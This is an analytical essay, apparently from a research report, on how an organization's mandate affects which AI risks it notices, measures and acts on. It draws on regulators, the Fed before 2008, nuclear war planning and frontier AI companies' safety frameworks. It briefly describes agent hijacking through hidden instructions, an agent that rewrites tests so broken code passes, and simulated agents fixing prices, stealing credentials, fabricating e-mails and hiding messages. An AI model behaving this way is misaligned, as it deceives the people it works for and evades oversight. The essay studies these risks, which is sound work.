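# How an organization's mandate shapes which AI risks it can see

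## What is a mandate, and what does it take to see a risk?

Organizations that now work on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) include the companies that train AI models, government institutes that test them, competition regulators, human rights bodies and development agencies. Each has a mandate, which is the job it is given by a law, a charter, funders or owners, and is judged on. Staff look for different dangers depending on their organization's mandate, even when they study the same technology.

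AI agents are a convenient case for comparing organizations, because organizations of very different kinds wrote about them in 2025 and 2026. An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser, an e-mail account or a bank card, to carry out a task in several steps without a person approving each one. Suppose an agent does a household's shopping and pays its bills.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, sees this agent mainly as a security threat. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) asks how to protect agents from strangers who might hijack them or exploit a hidden backdoor. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) sees a market problem. Its *Agentic AI and consumers*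 (2026) warns that an agent might not be a "faithful servant". It could steer its owner towards goods that pay the seller better, or make it hard to switch to a rival service. Sellers' agents could also learn to keep prices high by reacting to one another.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, has a committee for its data protection treaty, Convention 108. The committee's *Draft Guidelines on Privacy and Data Protection* (2026) describe how AI agents may interfere with people's rights, for instance by storing a user's history and inferring habits from it. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) saw mainly an opportunity in agents. Its *Reimagining Institutions in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) recounts a workshop in which an agent read and summarized mock job applications. Participants then worked out what agents could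 do for six invented institutions, including a state pension fund and an emergency medical service.

UNDP's agent worked for an office rather than a household, but the technology is the same. The four bodies also shared some concerns. The CMA's staff mentioned data protection, and UNDP's staff asked who takes responsibility when an agent gets something wrong. But the bodies differed in which concern they put first and in what they proposed to do.

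### Formal and working mandates

A formal mandate is the job as a statute, charter or official statement words it. A working mandate is the part of that job that staff, budgets and routines actually serve. CAISI's request suggests how the two can differ. Its legal basis is a statute on AI research that covers both safety and robustness to attack, but officials told respondents to keep to security, and gave wider adoption and American competitiveness among the reasons security matters. This is only one document, though, and the officials may simply have wanted manageable answers. Establishing a working mandate with any confidence would require several years of budgets, hiring records and publications.

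An organization's risk agenda is the set of risks that it studies, measures or acts on, as shown by its documents and work. The agenda is much easier to observe than the working mandate, but inferring the mandate from the agenda would make the claim that mandates shape agendas true by definition. A fair test of that claim has to identify the mandate from other evidence, such as the statute, the budget or the results that funders ask to see.

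On that kind of evidence, the five kinds of organization look quite different. Founders and investors create frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose models. They judge these companies on revenue, model quality and, to varying degrees, safety. A company can change, delay or withdraw its own model, which no outsider can do directly. Governments create safety institutes to test advanced models and study their risks, and judge the institutes on how useful their tests and advice are. *Mitigating Risks of AI Agent Systems* (2026), from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), describes CAISI, formerly the US AI Safety Institute, as industry's main contact in the US government for testing. Safety institutes usually cannot block a release.

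Legislatures create competition regulators and judge them on how well markets serve buyers. The CMA gave economic growth and household prosperity as its end goal in *AI and collusion* (2026). Competition regulators can investigate and punish firms. The CMA's new direct enforcement powers cover what a business's AI agents do, according to *CMA focus on agentic AI and impact on consumers* (2026), a briefing by the law firm HSF Kramer.

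States create human rights bodies by treaty or resolution and judge them on how well they promote and protect rights. The UN human rights office, for example, reports on its work under a General Assembly resolution (OHCHR, 2025). Most such bodies can investigate, advise and criticize but cannot give orders to companies. The legal scholar Yuval Shany found that hopes that they would hold technology firms to account "remain largely unmet".

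Member states also create development agencies. In its strategic plan, UNDP (2025) traced its mandate for human development to its member states. UNDP's *Thriving together* reports results as totals, such as the 132 countries the agency supported in fighting poverty from 2022 to 2024. These agencies can offer governments money and advice, but they have no authority over AI developers.

### Four steps in seeing a risk

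Seeing a risk takes an organization four steps: its staff notice the risk, classify it as their organization's problem, find a way to measure it, and act on it with whatever powers they have.

CAISI's work on agent hijacking covers nearly the whole sequence. An attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page or an e-mail, and the agent follows them. CAISI's staff noticed the weakness, treated it as a security flaw and ran experiments on it because, as NIST explained, mitigating such a risk depends on identifying and measuring it first. When it comes to acting, CAISI can only publish its findings and recommend defences, and developers decide whether to adopt them.

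Other risks drop out much earlier, sometimes because nobody in the organization notices them, which is hard to establish from outside. The main messages of the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) describe AI that now carries out complex tasks autonomously, and present its rapid spread as a "historic opportunity" for developing countries. The dangers they list are mostly dependence on a few suppliers and tools that fit local needs badly. They mention unsafe systems in passing, but not AI systems that pursue the wrong goal. The Bank's economists may never have considered that risk, or may equally have considered it and left it out of a summary, so its absence is weak evidence that they missed it.

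Written exclusions are better evidence, and they show organizations dropping risks at the classification stage. In a paper on AI and human well-being, the UN Foundation (2026), a charity that supports the UN's work, acknowledged that its framing leaves out autonomous weapons, biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and possible existential risks. The Foundation evidently knew of these risks and placed them out of scope.

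*The Human Line* (2025), a chair's summary of an expert meeting from the Council of Europe Commissioner for Human Rights, is a less clear-cut case. It lists loss of human control over very advanced AI among the most notable risks to human rights, but a few sentences later it says that focusing on fears of extinction "distracts from the real challenges". The two statements don't strictly conflict, since people could lose control of a system without dying out. Still, the group named a danger and then recommended focusing elsewhere, because it judged Europe's existing rules robust enough to deal with that danger.

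Some exclusions are harmless. CAISI's request also ruled out comments on people misusing agents for cyberattacks, but NIST has separate draft guidelines on that subject, so this looks like a division of labour. A blind spot is a risk that an organization fails to notice, or notices but does not treat as a problem, because of how its founders, funders or staff have defined its job. The sociologist Lynn Eden uses the term "organizational frame" for an organization's shared approach to what counts as a problem or a solution.

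An organization can still miss a risk that its staff accept as their responsibility if it has no way to measure it. UNDP's workshop participants worried that officials would hand work to AI agents and leave it unclear who was responsible. UNDP counts countries supported and people reached, and unclear responsibility inside a ministry will not show up in those totals. OHCHR has tried to get others to do the measuring. CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*, a summary of the office's 2026 report on AI, lists a recommendation that states require impact assessments, independent audits and monitoring of AI systems in real use.

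Acting on a risk is a further step. During a Human Rights Council session that ran until October 7, 2026, the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, said he shared industry insiders' concern that advanced AI could pose an existential risk to humanity. He proposed writing to AI companies to urge them to reduce the risks within their control, according to Prothom Alo's *AI could pose 'existential risk to humanity'*. Citizen Digital's *AI could pose 'existential' risk to humanity, UN rights chief warns* (2026) reported that he also called for countries that host AI to agree on red lines. He had noticed the risk and treated it as his office's business, but a letter was about the strongest instrument he had. The resolution that created his post dates from 1993, so a new mandate cannot explain the new concern. This counts against a strict reading of the idea that mandates determine what organizations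 see.

Several bodies can also notice a risk without any of them acting. The UK's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) brings together the CMA and the regulators for finance, data protection and communications, and in March 2026 the four published a joint study, *The Future of Agentic AI*. Lewis Silkin's *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026), a law firm's commentary, highlighted simulations in which researchers had observed agents fixing prices, stealing other users' credentials, fabricating e-mails and hiding messages inside ordinary text. According to MLex's *Challenges linked to agentic AI outpace existing oversight, say UK regulators* (2026), the regulators said that agents were outpacing existing oversight and blurring liability. One difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI*, is that a single agent can trigger duties under data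 protection, competition, financial and online safety law at the same time.

In *AI'll get that* (2026), the ICO, the data protection regulator, committed to monitoring agents throughout the year. Its concern was the security of personal information, whereas the CMA's had been prices and choice. On October 30, 2026, the four regulators issued a joint statement that, according to the CMA, sets out how existing law applies to personal agents. But the simulated behaviours show how regulators could still fail to act. The CMA is responsible for price fixing and the ICO for theft of personal data, but no particular regulator is responsible for hidden messages between agents that have not yet caused harm. The legal scholar William Buzbee uses the term "regulatory commons" for a problem that many regulators could address but each has reason to leave to the others.

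### Who owns a risk?

An unowned risk is one for which no single body has the duty, the information and the power to act. Four questions help to find such risks:

1. Who would notice the failure?
2. Who can measure it?
3. Who can compel a change?
4. Who answers for it if nobody prevents it, in the sense of having to explain, pay or resign?

Noticing and measuring a risk depend on information, compelling a change depends on power, and answering for failure depends on duty. A risk has an owner if the same body does all four.

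Suppose the household agent steers its owner towards overpriced insurance. Customers complain, so the CMA has a fair chance of noticing. It can demand documents from the business and compare what customers paid with what they could have paid. It can also order the business to stop, and fine it. The business is legally liable, and the CMA has to account to Parliament and ministers for how well it protects consumers. The CMA may still miss the case or handle it badly, but it is clearly the body responsible.

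### Why misalignment is hard to assign

An AI system is misaligned when it acts against the goals or values of its designers, its users or the people it affects. Suppose a software team asks an agent to fix a program so that it passes its automated tests. The repair is difficult, and the agent instead rewrites the tests to let the broken program pass. Engineers call this specification gaming, which means following the literal instruction while defeating its purpose.

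The four bodies from the opening comparison and the World Bank all have some notion of alignment, but they measure it against different things. CAISI included models with "misaligned objectives" in its request as a possible threat to the confidentiality, availability or integrity of data and systems. The CMA feared that shoppers who delegate too much would stop noticing when an agent was misaligned with their preferences. The Convention 108 committee wanted technology to stay aligned with fundamental rights. UNDP wanted agents to leave human judgement in charge, and the World Bank warned about imported tools whose advice does not align with local norms. The agent that rewrote the tests does not fit easily into any of these. Its action could be called a breach of integrity, but the team had given it permission to edit the files.

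Part of the trouble is that much security work starts from an attacker, and there may be no malicious user. Here, everybody wanted a working program. CAISI deserves some credit for explicitly including uncompromised models, which many security checklists would omit.

There may also be no identifiable victim. If the faulty program goes into use, the harm might be spread thinly over thousands of people, or never appear. Consumer law requires a customer who lost out, and data protection law requires a person whose data someone mishandled. Human rights bodies have begun to loosen the requirement for an identifiable victim. The June 2026 OHCHR report covers group-based and cumulative harms, and the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's account of the report mentions cumulative effects from multiple AI agents.

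There may also be no defective part. The model did what its training had rewarded, the software around it ran as designed, and the instruction was reasonable, so an inspector who checked each component would pass them all. The Convention 108 committee faced a version of this problem when it distinguished risks in a model from risks in the larger system around it. It noted that accountable actors are hard to identify when several firms each supply a layer of the system.

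The four questions have different answers in this case. A colleague on the software team might notice the problem if they reread the tests. The company that trained the model is best placed to measure how often it happens, though a safety institute could do so with enough access. Only the company can retrain the model. A competition regulator would need an affected consumer before it could order anything, and a data protection regulator would need an affected data subject. The software team is accountable to its customers, but whether the AI company is accountable to anyone probably depends on the contract.

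Many misaligned acts are easier to assign to an organization's mandate than this one. If the agents that stole credentials in simulation had done so in real life, there would have been identifiable victims. A risk that no organization's mandate covers can also get plenty of attention. For example, a company that sells coding agents has strong commercial reasons to stop them cheating on tests, because its customers will find out. That incentive is weaker when customers can't tell that anything went wrong.

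## How does a mandate narrow what an organization notices?

Organizations notice risks through their employees, and the oldest evidence concerns individual managers. In 1958 DeWitt Dearborn and Herbert Simon gave 23 middle managers a long case about a steel company's operations and asked each to name the problem that a new company president should deal with first. According to *I'll See It When I Believe It*, a chapter on selective perception in *Decide and Conquer*, five of the six sales executives (83%) put sales first, compared with five of the other 17 managers (29%). Four of the five production executives named the company's organization instead.

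The managers had nothing to gain by promoting their own specialty in somebody else's company, so Dearborn and Simon put the pattern down to habit: people who spend years pursuing a department's goals learn to look for whatever bears on those goals. The sample is small, though, and if the ten people who chose sales had been picked at random from the 23, there would have been a 3 to 4% chance of including at least five of the six sales executives. Three of the four accountants also chose sales. Dearborn and Simon explained that these accountants analysed product profitability and worked closely with the sales staff, so people's daily tasks may matter more than the name of their department.

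Later researchers had trouble finding the effect. James Walsh, in *Selectivity and Selective Perception* (1988), gave a larger group of managers a similar exercise and found little sign that their careers had narrowed what they saw. Waller, Huber and Glick (1995), in *Functional background as a determinant of executives' selective perception*, studied top executives in their own firms rather than in a classroom, and found that work experience had no effect on which changes the executives perceived in their organizations' environments. This is a problem for the theory because most new risks are changes in the environment.

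Beyer, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (1997), in *The selective perception of managers revisited*, repeated both Dearborn and Simon's study and Walsh's, and traced the disagreement between them to procedure. Managers perceived more broadly when the researchers encouraged them to identify more problems. Some of the narrowness Dearborn and Simon found therefore came from asking for only one problem. Beyer and colleagues still found that experience affected perception, but experience in an area was more often linked to overlooking certain problems than to noticing extra ones.

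A manager who names one problem, then, has not necessarily missed the others. But organizations routinely ask for only one, because a committee's agenda has room for a few items and a budget has a fixed number of lines. When NIST told people commenting on AI agents to keep to security, it limited the question much as Dearborn and Simon had, and it probably got narrower answers than its respondents could have given.

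### What the organization rewards

Staff can also know about a risk but have no reason to spend time on it. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published the standard analysis of this problem in 1991. In their model, an employee divides effort between several tasks, and the employer can measure performance on some tasks better than on others. If the employee cares how many hours they work but not which task fills them, they will work on two tasks only if an extra hour earns the same reward in each. If the employer cannot measure one of the tasks, an extra hour on it earns nothing, and any bonus for the other task draws hours away from it. An employer who needs both tasks done may therefore do better to pay a flat salary. One of their examples is that teachers paid by their pupils' test scores may neglect whatever the tests leave out.

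The same logic applies to an office whose funders judge it on part of its work. Here is a toy case with invented numbers. An office has 100 staff-days to divide between two jobs. One is testing products against a published checklist, which its funders score. The other is looking for unfamiliar dangers, which they do not score, although the staff take some professional pride in it. If the office spends x days on testing, testing is worth √x to it and the search for unfamiliar dangers is worth 0.2√(100 − x). The square roots mean that each extra day on a job adds less than the day before. The office chooses x to make this total as large as possible:

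√x + 0.2√(100 − x)

At the best split, one more day adds the same value to either job:

1/(2√x) = 0.2/(2√(100 − x))

Rearranging gives 100 − x = 0.04x, so x = 100/1.04, or about 96. The office therefore spends about 96 days on testing and 4 on searching for unfamiliar dangers. If it valued both jobs equally, it would spend 50 days on each.

The office values testing five times as much as searching but gives it 25 times as many days, because with square roots the ratio of days is the square of the ratio of weights. If the public cares equally about both jobs, it loses about 17% of the value it could have had. The square root formula also implies that even the first day of searching finds something. If the search is instead worthless below 20 days and follows the same formula above that, the office does best to drop it, since 100 days of testing are worth 10 to the office, while 80 days of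 testing and 20 of searching are worth about 9.8.

Everyone in this office may believe that unfamiliar dangers are important, and a visitor who interviewed the staff might be impressed by how much they worry about them. The arithmetic depends on made-up weights, and real employees often do unrewarded work because they think it matters. Still, the example suggests that timesheets are a better guide to a working mandate than interviews and mission statements.

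### Nuclear blast without nuclear fire

Incentives of this kind could in principle change with next year's budget. Gaps in expertise are harder to reverse. Over decades, an organization can build up expert knowledge about one danger and none about another, until the neglected danger seems impossible to study.

Lynn Eden described such a case in her book *Whole World on Fire* (2004). For more than half a century, US war planners calculated the blast damage from nuclear weapons but left out the fire damage, even though fire had burned large parts of Tokyo, Dresden, Hiroshima and Nagasaki in the Second World War. The historian of technology Hughes recounted in *Comments on Lynn Eden’s Whole World on Fire* (2006) that the fire after a July 1943 raid on Hamburg produced hurricane-force winds and burned out more than five square miles within six hours.

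Shortly after the war, the analysts who predicted bomb damage concluded that fire depended on too many variables, such as the weather, for anyone to calculate it, but they thought blast was manageable. Eden explained in *Response to My Critics* (2006) that her account of what followed starts with the organization's history and goals. The military's declared aim was precise attacks on military and industrial targets, so it focused on how to destroy particular structures and recruited experts for that problem. The experts produced knowledge about blast, and their colleagues built it into what Eden calls knowledge-laden organizational routines, which are standard procedures that incorporate expert findings. A planner who follows such a procedure gets a figure for blast damage without having to know any physics or ask why there is no figure for fire. Without a figure, fire had no place in the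 war plan, so there was little reason to pay anyone to develop a method for predicting it.

The physicists Harold Brode and Theodore Postol argued that the analysts had been wrong. They said that when larger weapons exploded in or near cities, fire would usually destroy a wider area than blast in most kinds of weather, and that scientists could predict fire damage about as well as blast damage. The disagreement was partly over scale. Brode's group modelled a whole burning region as one system, while the researchers who thought such fires unpredictable modelled fire spreading from place to place, a scale Postol thought much too small. In 1992 the Pentagon decided not to rethink fire damage in its war plan, and in 2006 Eden wrote that the advocates of including it had still not won.

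The focus on blast was the planners' organizational frame. Eden's term covers how staff represent a problem, which strategies they use on it and what they require of a solution. Psychologists use "framing" for the effect of describing the same outcome as lives saved or as lives lost. An organizational frame acts earlier, by affecting which outcomes anybody calculates. Eden describes a briefing on the nuclear war plan at which an audience member asked how many people the plan would kill. The officer replied that they were talking about "counter-military operations" and carried on.

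Hughes suspected a simpler explanation, that planners found mass fire too horrible to think about or feared that citizens who understood it would turn against nuclear weapons. Eden had considered both possibilities and found no particular sensitivity about fire among the military, and no fear that the details of their calculations would reach the public. General Curtis LeMay, who ran the bombing campaign against Japan, spoke quite cheerfully about roasted targets. But Eden's evidence came mostly from deep in the bureaucracy, and she accepted that a study of senior Air Force officers might find more moral concern.

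Hughes also proposed replacing Eden's set of concepts with a single one, organizational momentum, because large organizations with a lot of capital, staff and routines are hard to redirect. Momentum explains why the planners stuck with blast for so long, but not why they started with it, which Eden's concepts explain better.

Among other complaints, the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson said the book neglected presidents and their nuclear policies. Eden answered that presidential directives leave the military much autonomy in how it calculates damage, and that she saw no sign that the White House was behind the 1992 decision. Gusterson also wanted a comparison with Britain and Russia. Eden agreed, but she had asked historians about the British and a few retired generals about the Soviet side, without success. The missing comparison is the most serious gap in judging whether the mandate was the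 cause. The physics was the same in every country, so a military with a different job and a different method would have been very informative.

Gusterson also complained that Eden had taken sides on the science. Sociologists of science often follow a rule of symmetry, which means they explain true and false beliefs by the same kinds of causes and never say that a belief prevailed because it was true. Eden had meant to write a neutral book, but Postol and Brode convinced her, and she decided to say so. The sociologist Renee Anspach praised her for it. Anyone who wants to call something a blind spot seems to have to take a side in this way, because if mass fire really had been impossible to predict, leaving it out would have been sensible. Gusterson doubted the physicists' computer models and thought they might rest on fudge factors, and Eden conceded that the physical world could still prove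 them wrong.

Fire damage is damage, and predicting damage was the planners' job, so nothing in their formal mandate obviously excluded it.

### The Federal Reserve before 2008

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had an even plainer duty towards the risk it neglected. A 2005 Fed guide listed among its core duties keeping the financial system stable and containing systemic risk, the danger that trouble in one firm or market spreads to the whole system. The Fed also had about 2,500 supervisory staff and 500 economists. Its powers were narrower than its duties, because it shared bank regulation with two other agencies and had no authority over many of the newer financial firms, but no other regulator was as well placed to see what was coming.

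The financial crisis began in the housing market. Lenders had given subprime mortgages to people with weak credit. Financial firms bundled these mortgages into securities, then cut up and rebundled the securities into collateralized debt obligations (CDOs). Other firms sold insurance against default, called credit default swaps (CDSs). When house prices fell, losses spread to the lenders, the holders of the securities and CDOs, and the sellers of the CDSs.

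Golub, Kaya and Reay (2015), in *What Were They Thinking?*, studied how much of this the Fed had noticed. They relied mainly on transcripts of the Federal Open Market Committee, which meets eight times a year to set interest rates, and counted key words in every meeting from 2003 to 2007. Words related to inflation usually came up hundreds of times in a meeting, and words related to growth almost as often. Subprime mortgages, CDOs and CDSs rarely came up until 2007.

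Golub and colleagues accepted that a committee that sets interest rates will naturally talk about inflation, but they also searched the Fed's other publications, which numbered between 1,200 and 1,500 a year, and found much the same. From 2002 to 2004, only about two to four documents a year touched on subprime mortgages or on bundling mortgages into securities. That rose to between five and seven in 2005 and 2006. In 2007, when the crisis was already under way, more than 40 dealt with subprime lending.

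The Fed had also faced a similar crisis in 1998, when it arranged a rescue of Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that had borrowed enormous sums to trade in derivatives. Governor Laurence Meyer told the committee that the episode was important to study, and admitted that reporters who called him knew more about the fund than he did. After one follow-up call, committee members mentioned the episode twice between 1999 and 2006, both times in passing.

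The transcripts give some idea of what people thought about the risks they did mention, which word counts can't. In June 2005 the committee heard five staff reports on housing. One economist warned that house prices might be as much as 20% too high. Jack Guynn, president of the Atlanta Fed, reported that his supervisory staff considered parts of Florida "an accident waiting to happen". Governor Susan Bies said that private firms were bundling risky loans and asked where market discipline would take effect. By the end of the second day Bies was "not overly concerned", because banks had record profits and plenty of capital. In September she raised the new mortgage markets again, and when she finished, the chairman, Alan Greenspan, suggested a coffee break.

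At a meeting in December 2006, Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke summed up the prevailing view that housing and cars, only about 15% of the economy, were doing badly while the rest was doing well. This is a reasonable way to think about how falling house prices affect spending and jobs, but it is no help in understanding a chain of financial contracts in which a small loss can bring down a large bank. The Fed noticed the housing boom but misclassified it as a matter of consumer spending, which its usual tools would be enough to handle.

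Fligstein, Brundage and Schultz (2017) came to a similar view from the same transcripts in *Seeing Like the Fed*, arguing that the committee's main frame was macroeconomic theory, which describes an economy through totals such as output, prices and employment. In their working paper, *Why the Federal Reserve Failed to See the Financial Crisis of 2008*, they analysed the meetings from 2000 to 2008 with topic modelling, a statistical method that groups words which tend to occur together to show which subjects dominate a text and which overlap. Macroeconomics dominated throughout. The committee discussed the ingredients of the crisis, but in separate conversations that it never connected. Its members also tended to interpret discomforting facts in a positive light. Even after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, they had surprisingly little idea that a serious meltdown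 was under way.

### Four explanations for the Fed's inattention

Golub and colleagues tested four explanations against the record. One was regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the interests of the industry it regulates. They found no evidence of bribery or corruption, but pointed out that nobody would expect to find it in documents that the Fed releases to the public. A subtler kind of capture, in which regulators drift towards the industry's outlook, is possible but very hard to prove. It also fits poorly with their finding that, in four of the Fed's regular collections of business anecdotes, contacts in manufacturing, shops and other ordinary trades outnumbered contacts in finance by about seven to one.

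Golub and colleagues preferred to speak of a dominant paradigm rather than free-market ideology: control inflation, trust financial firms to look after their own interests, and clean up after bubbles instead of trying to prevent them. Cleaning up had seemed to work after the dot-com crash of 2001. Ideology was a possible explanation mainly because of Greenspan, who told Congress in 2008, "I do have an ideology". But in 2005 he had warned publicly that the failure of a leading derivatives dealer could spread losses to others. Bernanke had a reputation for being more open to different views, yet the committee under him paid no more attention to mortgage finance until the crisis began.

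The transcripts partly support the idea that unrealistic economic models were to blame. The Fed's main forecasting model assumed that house prices affected the economy chiefly by making consumers feel richer or poorer. In September 2007 the research director, David Stockton, admitted that much of what had happened in financial markets did not "directly feed into our models". But the committee rarely discussed academic work. Although almost two-thirds of the Fed's top officials had doctorates in economics, nobody in the transcripts from 1996 to 2007 mentioned the efficient markets hypothesis, the theory critics most often blame for the crisis.

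Fligstein's group would put much more weight on economics than this. The absence of citations doesn't really count against their view, since people seldom cite what they take for granted. The disagreement matters in practice because, if economics was at fault, the same economists would probably have missed the crisis under any job description.

Golub and colleagues stressed organizational routine most in their explanation. Committee members spoke in turn for about five minutes each, so a worrying remark seldom got a reply. They valued consensus and spent much of their time on the exact wording of public statements. They relied on a staff briefing known as the Greenbook, and over 60% of their comments on it were supportive. In January 2006, 3 of the 51 pages in its main part covered finance. The division that supervised banks was the part of the Fed most likely to know about bad loans, but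 between 1996 and 2007 its staff attended only the meeting on the hedge fund, the 2005 session on housing and the last two meetings of 2007.

This is persuasive, but transcripts are an excellent source on how people run meetings and don't record their private conversations with bankers. Anyone working from them is likely to find more evidence for routines than for capture, regardless of which mattered more.

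The researchers have also been inconsistent about the explanation most closely tied to a mandate. In the article, they wrote that the dominant paradigm narrowed the Fed's mandate to inflation targeting, but in their summary for VoxEU, an economics site, they listed a narrow focus on inflation targeting among the explanations with only limited validity, because the Fed had applied its inflation goal flexibly. Both statements can be true if the Fed was flexible about how it pursued inflation and growth but seldom looked beyond them. Still, their work doesn't prove that the Fed's mandate blinded it.

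The Fed's record does show that a written duty is not enough. Systemic risk was in the formal mandate, but the working mandate largely left it out. The toy office suggests one reason. Inflation had a monthly figure, the committee made a decision about it eight times a year, and the whole country would soon know if the committee got it wrong. Systemic risk had no agreed measure and no regular decision, so a bank supervisor who was worried about Florida had no obvious meeting in which to raise it. Many of the Fed's researchers were also building careers on articles in academic journals, and some of its research departments set pay partly by a points system for publications.

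### Separating the mandate from its rivals

Attributing all of this to the working mandate merely because of what staff paid attention to would be circular. Testing that explanation requires cases in which the mandate and the other possible causes would draw staff's attention to different things.

Regulatory capture is the easiest alternative explanation to separate from the effect of a mandate. A captured regulator would be expected to overlook the risks its industry wants overlooked and stay alert to others. But nuclear planners had no regulated industry to please, and the managers reading about a steel company had nobody to please, so capture cannot explain narrow attention in general. It could still explain particular cases, including some of what happened at the Fed.

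If elected leaders decide what an agency looks for, its focus should shift when new leaders take office. The planners ignored fire under presidents of both parties for half a century, so it is unlikely that any one administration was responsible. A political motive that all administrations shared is harder to rule out. For instance, estimates that leave out fire make each weapon look less destructive, which makes a large arsenal easier to justify.

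The effect of expertise is much harder to separate from that of the mandate, because in Eden's account the organization's goals determined which experts it hired. A good test would compare people with the same training in organizations with different jobs, and the years before 2008 offer a rough version. Claudio Borio and William White, economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, raised concerns about financial stability in 2003. Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), warned the Fed's annual conference in 2005 that bankers' pay encouraged herd behaviour at the risk of catastrophe. Their training was much like that of the Fed's staff, so an education in economics did not in itself prevent anyone from seeing the danger. But the IMF as an institution missed the crisis too, even though watching for financial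 trouble was part of its job, so a suitable mandate evidently didn't help it much. Its evaluation office, which Golub and colleagues cite, blamed uniform methods and staff who worked in silos.

The best evidence that a mandate shapes attention would come from an organization that acquired a new duty, with money and deadlines attached, while keeping the same staff, political masters and relations with industry. If the mandate matters, attention should shift toward the new duty within a few years, and much less where legislators changed only the text. Congress strengthened the Fed's oversight of large financial firms after 2008, but the crisis would have drawn attention to systemic risk under any mandate. A better test requires a change of duties that no disaster brought about, which is difficult to find. Researchers can now measure shifts in attention over long periods. *The Financial Instability*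 (Kanelis, Kranzmann and Siklos, 2025) used large language models to track concerns about financial stability in the Fed committee's minutes from 1993 to 2022.

An experiment would avoid that problem. Researchers could recruit people with similar training, give them all the same account of an AI incident, and randomly assign each of them to play a competition regulator, a safety institute or a development agency. Within each role, half would name the main problem and half would list every problem they could find, as in Beyer and colleagues' comparison. If the roles produced different main problems but similar lists, the mandate would be affecting what people put first, and if the lists also differed, it would be affecting what they notice. However, playing a role for an afternoon is very different from working in a job for ten years, so finding no difference would be only weak evidence that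 mandates have no effect.

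## What do frontier AI companies look for, and what do they leave out?

Frontier AI companies build and sell capable models, but they also try to prevent the disasters those models could cause. These two jobs can conflict. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), safety work can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities", and the company publishes its safety goals partly because staff might otherwise struggle to find time and money for them. But safety sometimes comes first. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* on November 30 that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up with development.

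These companies also have unusual freedom to decide what their safety work covers. When Anthropic and OpenAI published their first safety frameworks in 2023, no law specified which disasters they had to prevent. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organization GovAI, describes the frameworks as a foundation for later rules in California, New York and the European Union.

### From a named danger to a safeguard

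A safety framework sets out which dangerous abilities a company's staff test for, how much ability is too much, and what the company will do when a model crosses that line. For example, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks cybersecurity and sets two thresholds for it, and OpenAI has recently had to apply these rules. A model reaches the High threshold if, for instance, it can automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help.

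Staff test new models against these thresholds. A High result requires security controls, protection against misuse before outside release, and safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale use inside the company. A Critical result also requires safeguards during development. A group of senior staff recommends what is needed, and OpenAI's leaders, overseen by a board committee, can accept or reject the advice.

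According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), the model Astra was the first to reach the Critical threshold. The 2025 framework specified no safeguards for that level and required OpenAI to halt development until it had specified them. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework and that OpenAI's new monitoring had a computing overhead of about 20%.

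The other two companies follow much the same sequence. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), staff run "early warning" tests meant to flag a dangerous ability before a model fully has it. A model that reaches a critical level needs a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Anthropic relies less on fixed tests. Every three to six months, it publishes a report assessing whether the benefits of its models justify their risks.

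The three companies' lists of dangers overlap heavily but not completely.

| Danger | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Two thresholds | Tracked | Critical level |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | No threshold | Under research | Critical level |
| Cyberattack | No threshold | Tracked | Critical level |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Threshold | Tracked | Critical level |
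| Misaligned models | Threshold for high-stakes settings | Several abilities under research, such as undermining safeguards | Lower-level threshold for stealth and situational awareness |
| Use of AI to manipulate people | No threshold | Not listed | Critical level |

A company may recognize a risk even where this table shows a gap. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) plainly regards cyberattack as a serious risk, though Anthropic, the company he runs, has no threshold for it. Anthropic leaves harms outside its framework to its usage policy and its research on societal impacts. Anthropic and OpenAI also deal with legal requirements in separate documents, such as the governance framework that OpenAI (2026) published in May to match Californian and European rules.

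The misalignment row deserves more suspicion because OpenAI mostly treats misalignment as something that makes another danger worse. If a model is good at undermining its safeguards, the framework requires a response only when the model is also highly capable in a tracked category. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, points out that cybersecurity is the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment.

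### Persuasion as a test of scope

OpenAI's first framework, in 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons and model autonomy. The 2025 version does not list persuasion as a tracked danger or as one under research. According to Fortune (2025), some AI safety experts praised the new version's clearer risk categories, while others, including former OpenAI employee Steven Adler, raised concerns.

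Google did the opposite five months later. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reported that the company had added the risk of "harmful manipulation", meaning the misuse of a model to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations.

The three companies sell similar products and hire from much the same pool of researchers, so technology and staff expertise do not easily explain the difference. It seems to come more from where each company chose to draw the line between catastrophe and ordinary harm.

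Difficulty of measurement may have influenced that decision, but it did not determine it. Google DeepMind (2026) has described a way to measure manipulation. Researchers recruit people, record their attitudes, and randomly assign them to one of three conditions: material with no AI involved, a model not explicitly told to steer them, or a model told to do so. The researchers then record attitudes again and observe what participants do. This is slower than giving a model a set of hacking problems, and Google DeepMind still calls its manipulation threshold exploratory.

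Even Google's threshold is about people who misuse a model to manipulate others. It doesn't cover a chatbot that flatters its user when nobody intends any harm.

### Harms that fit the format

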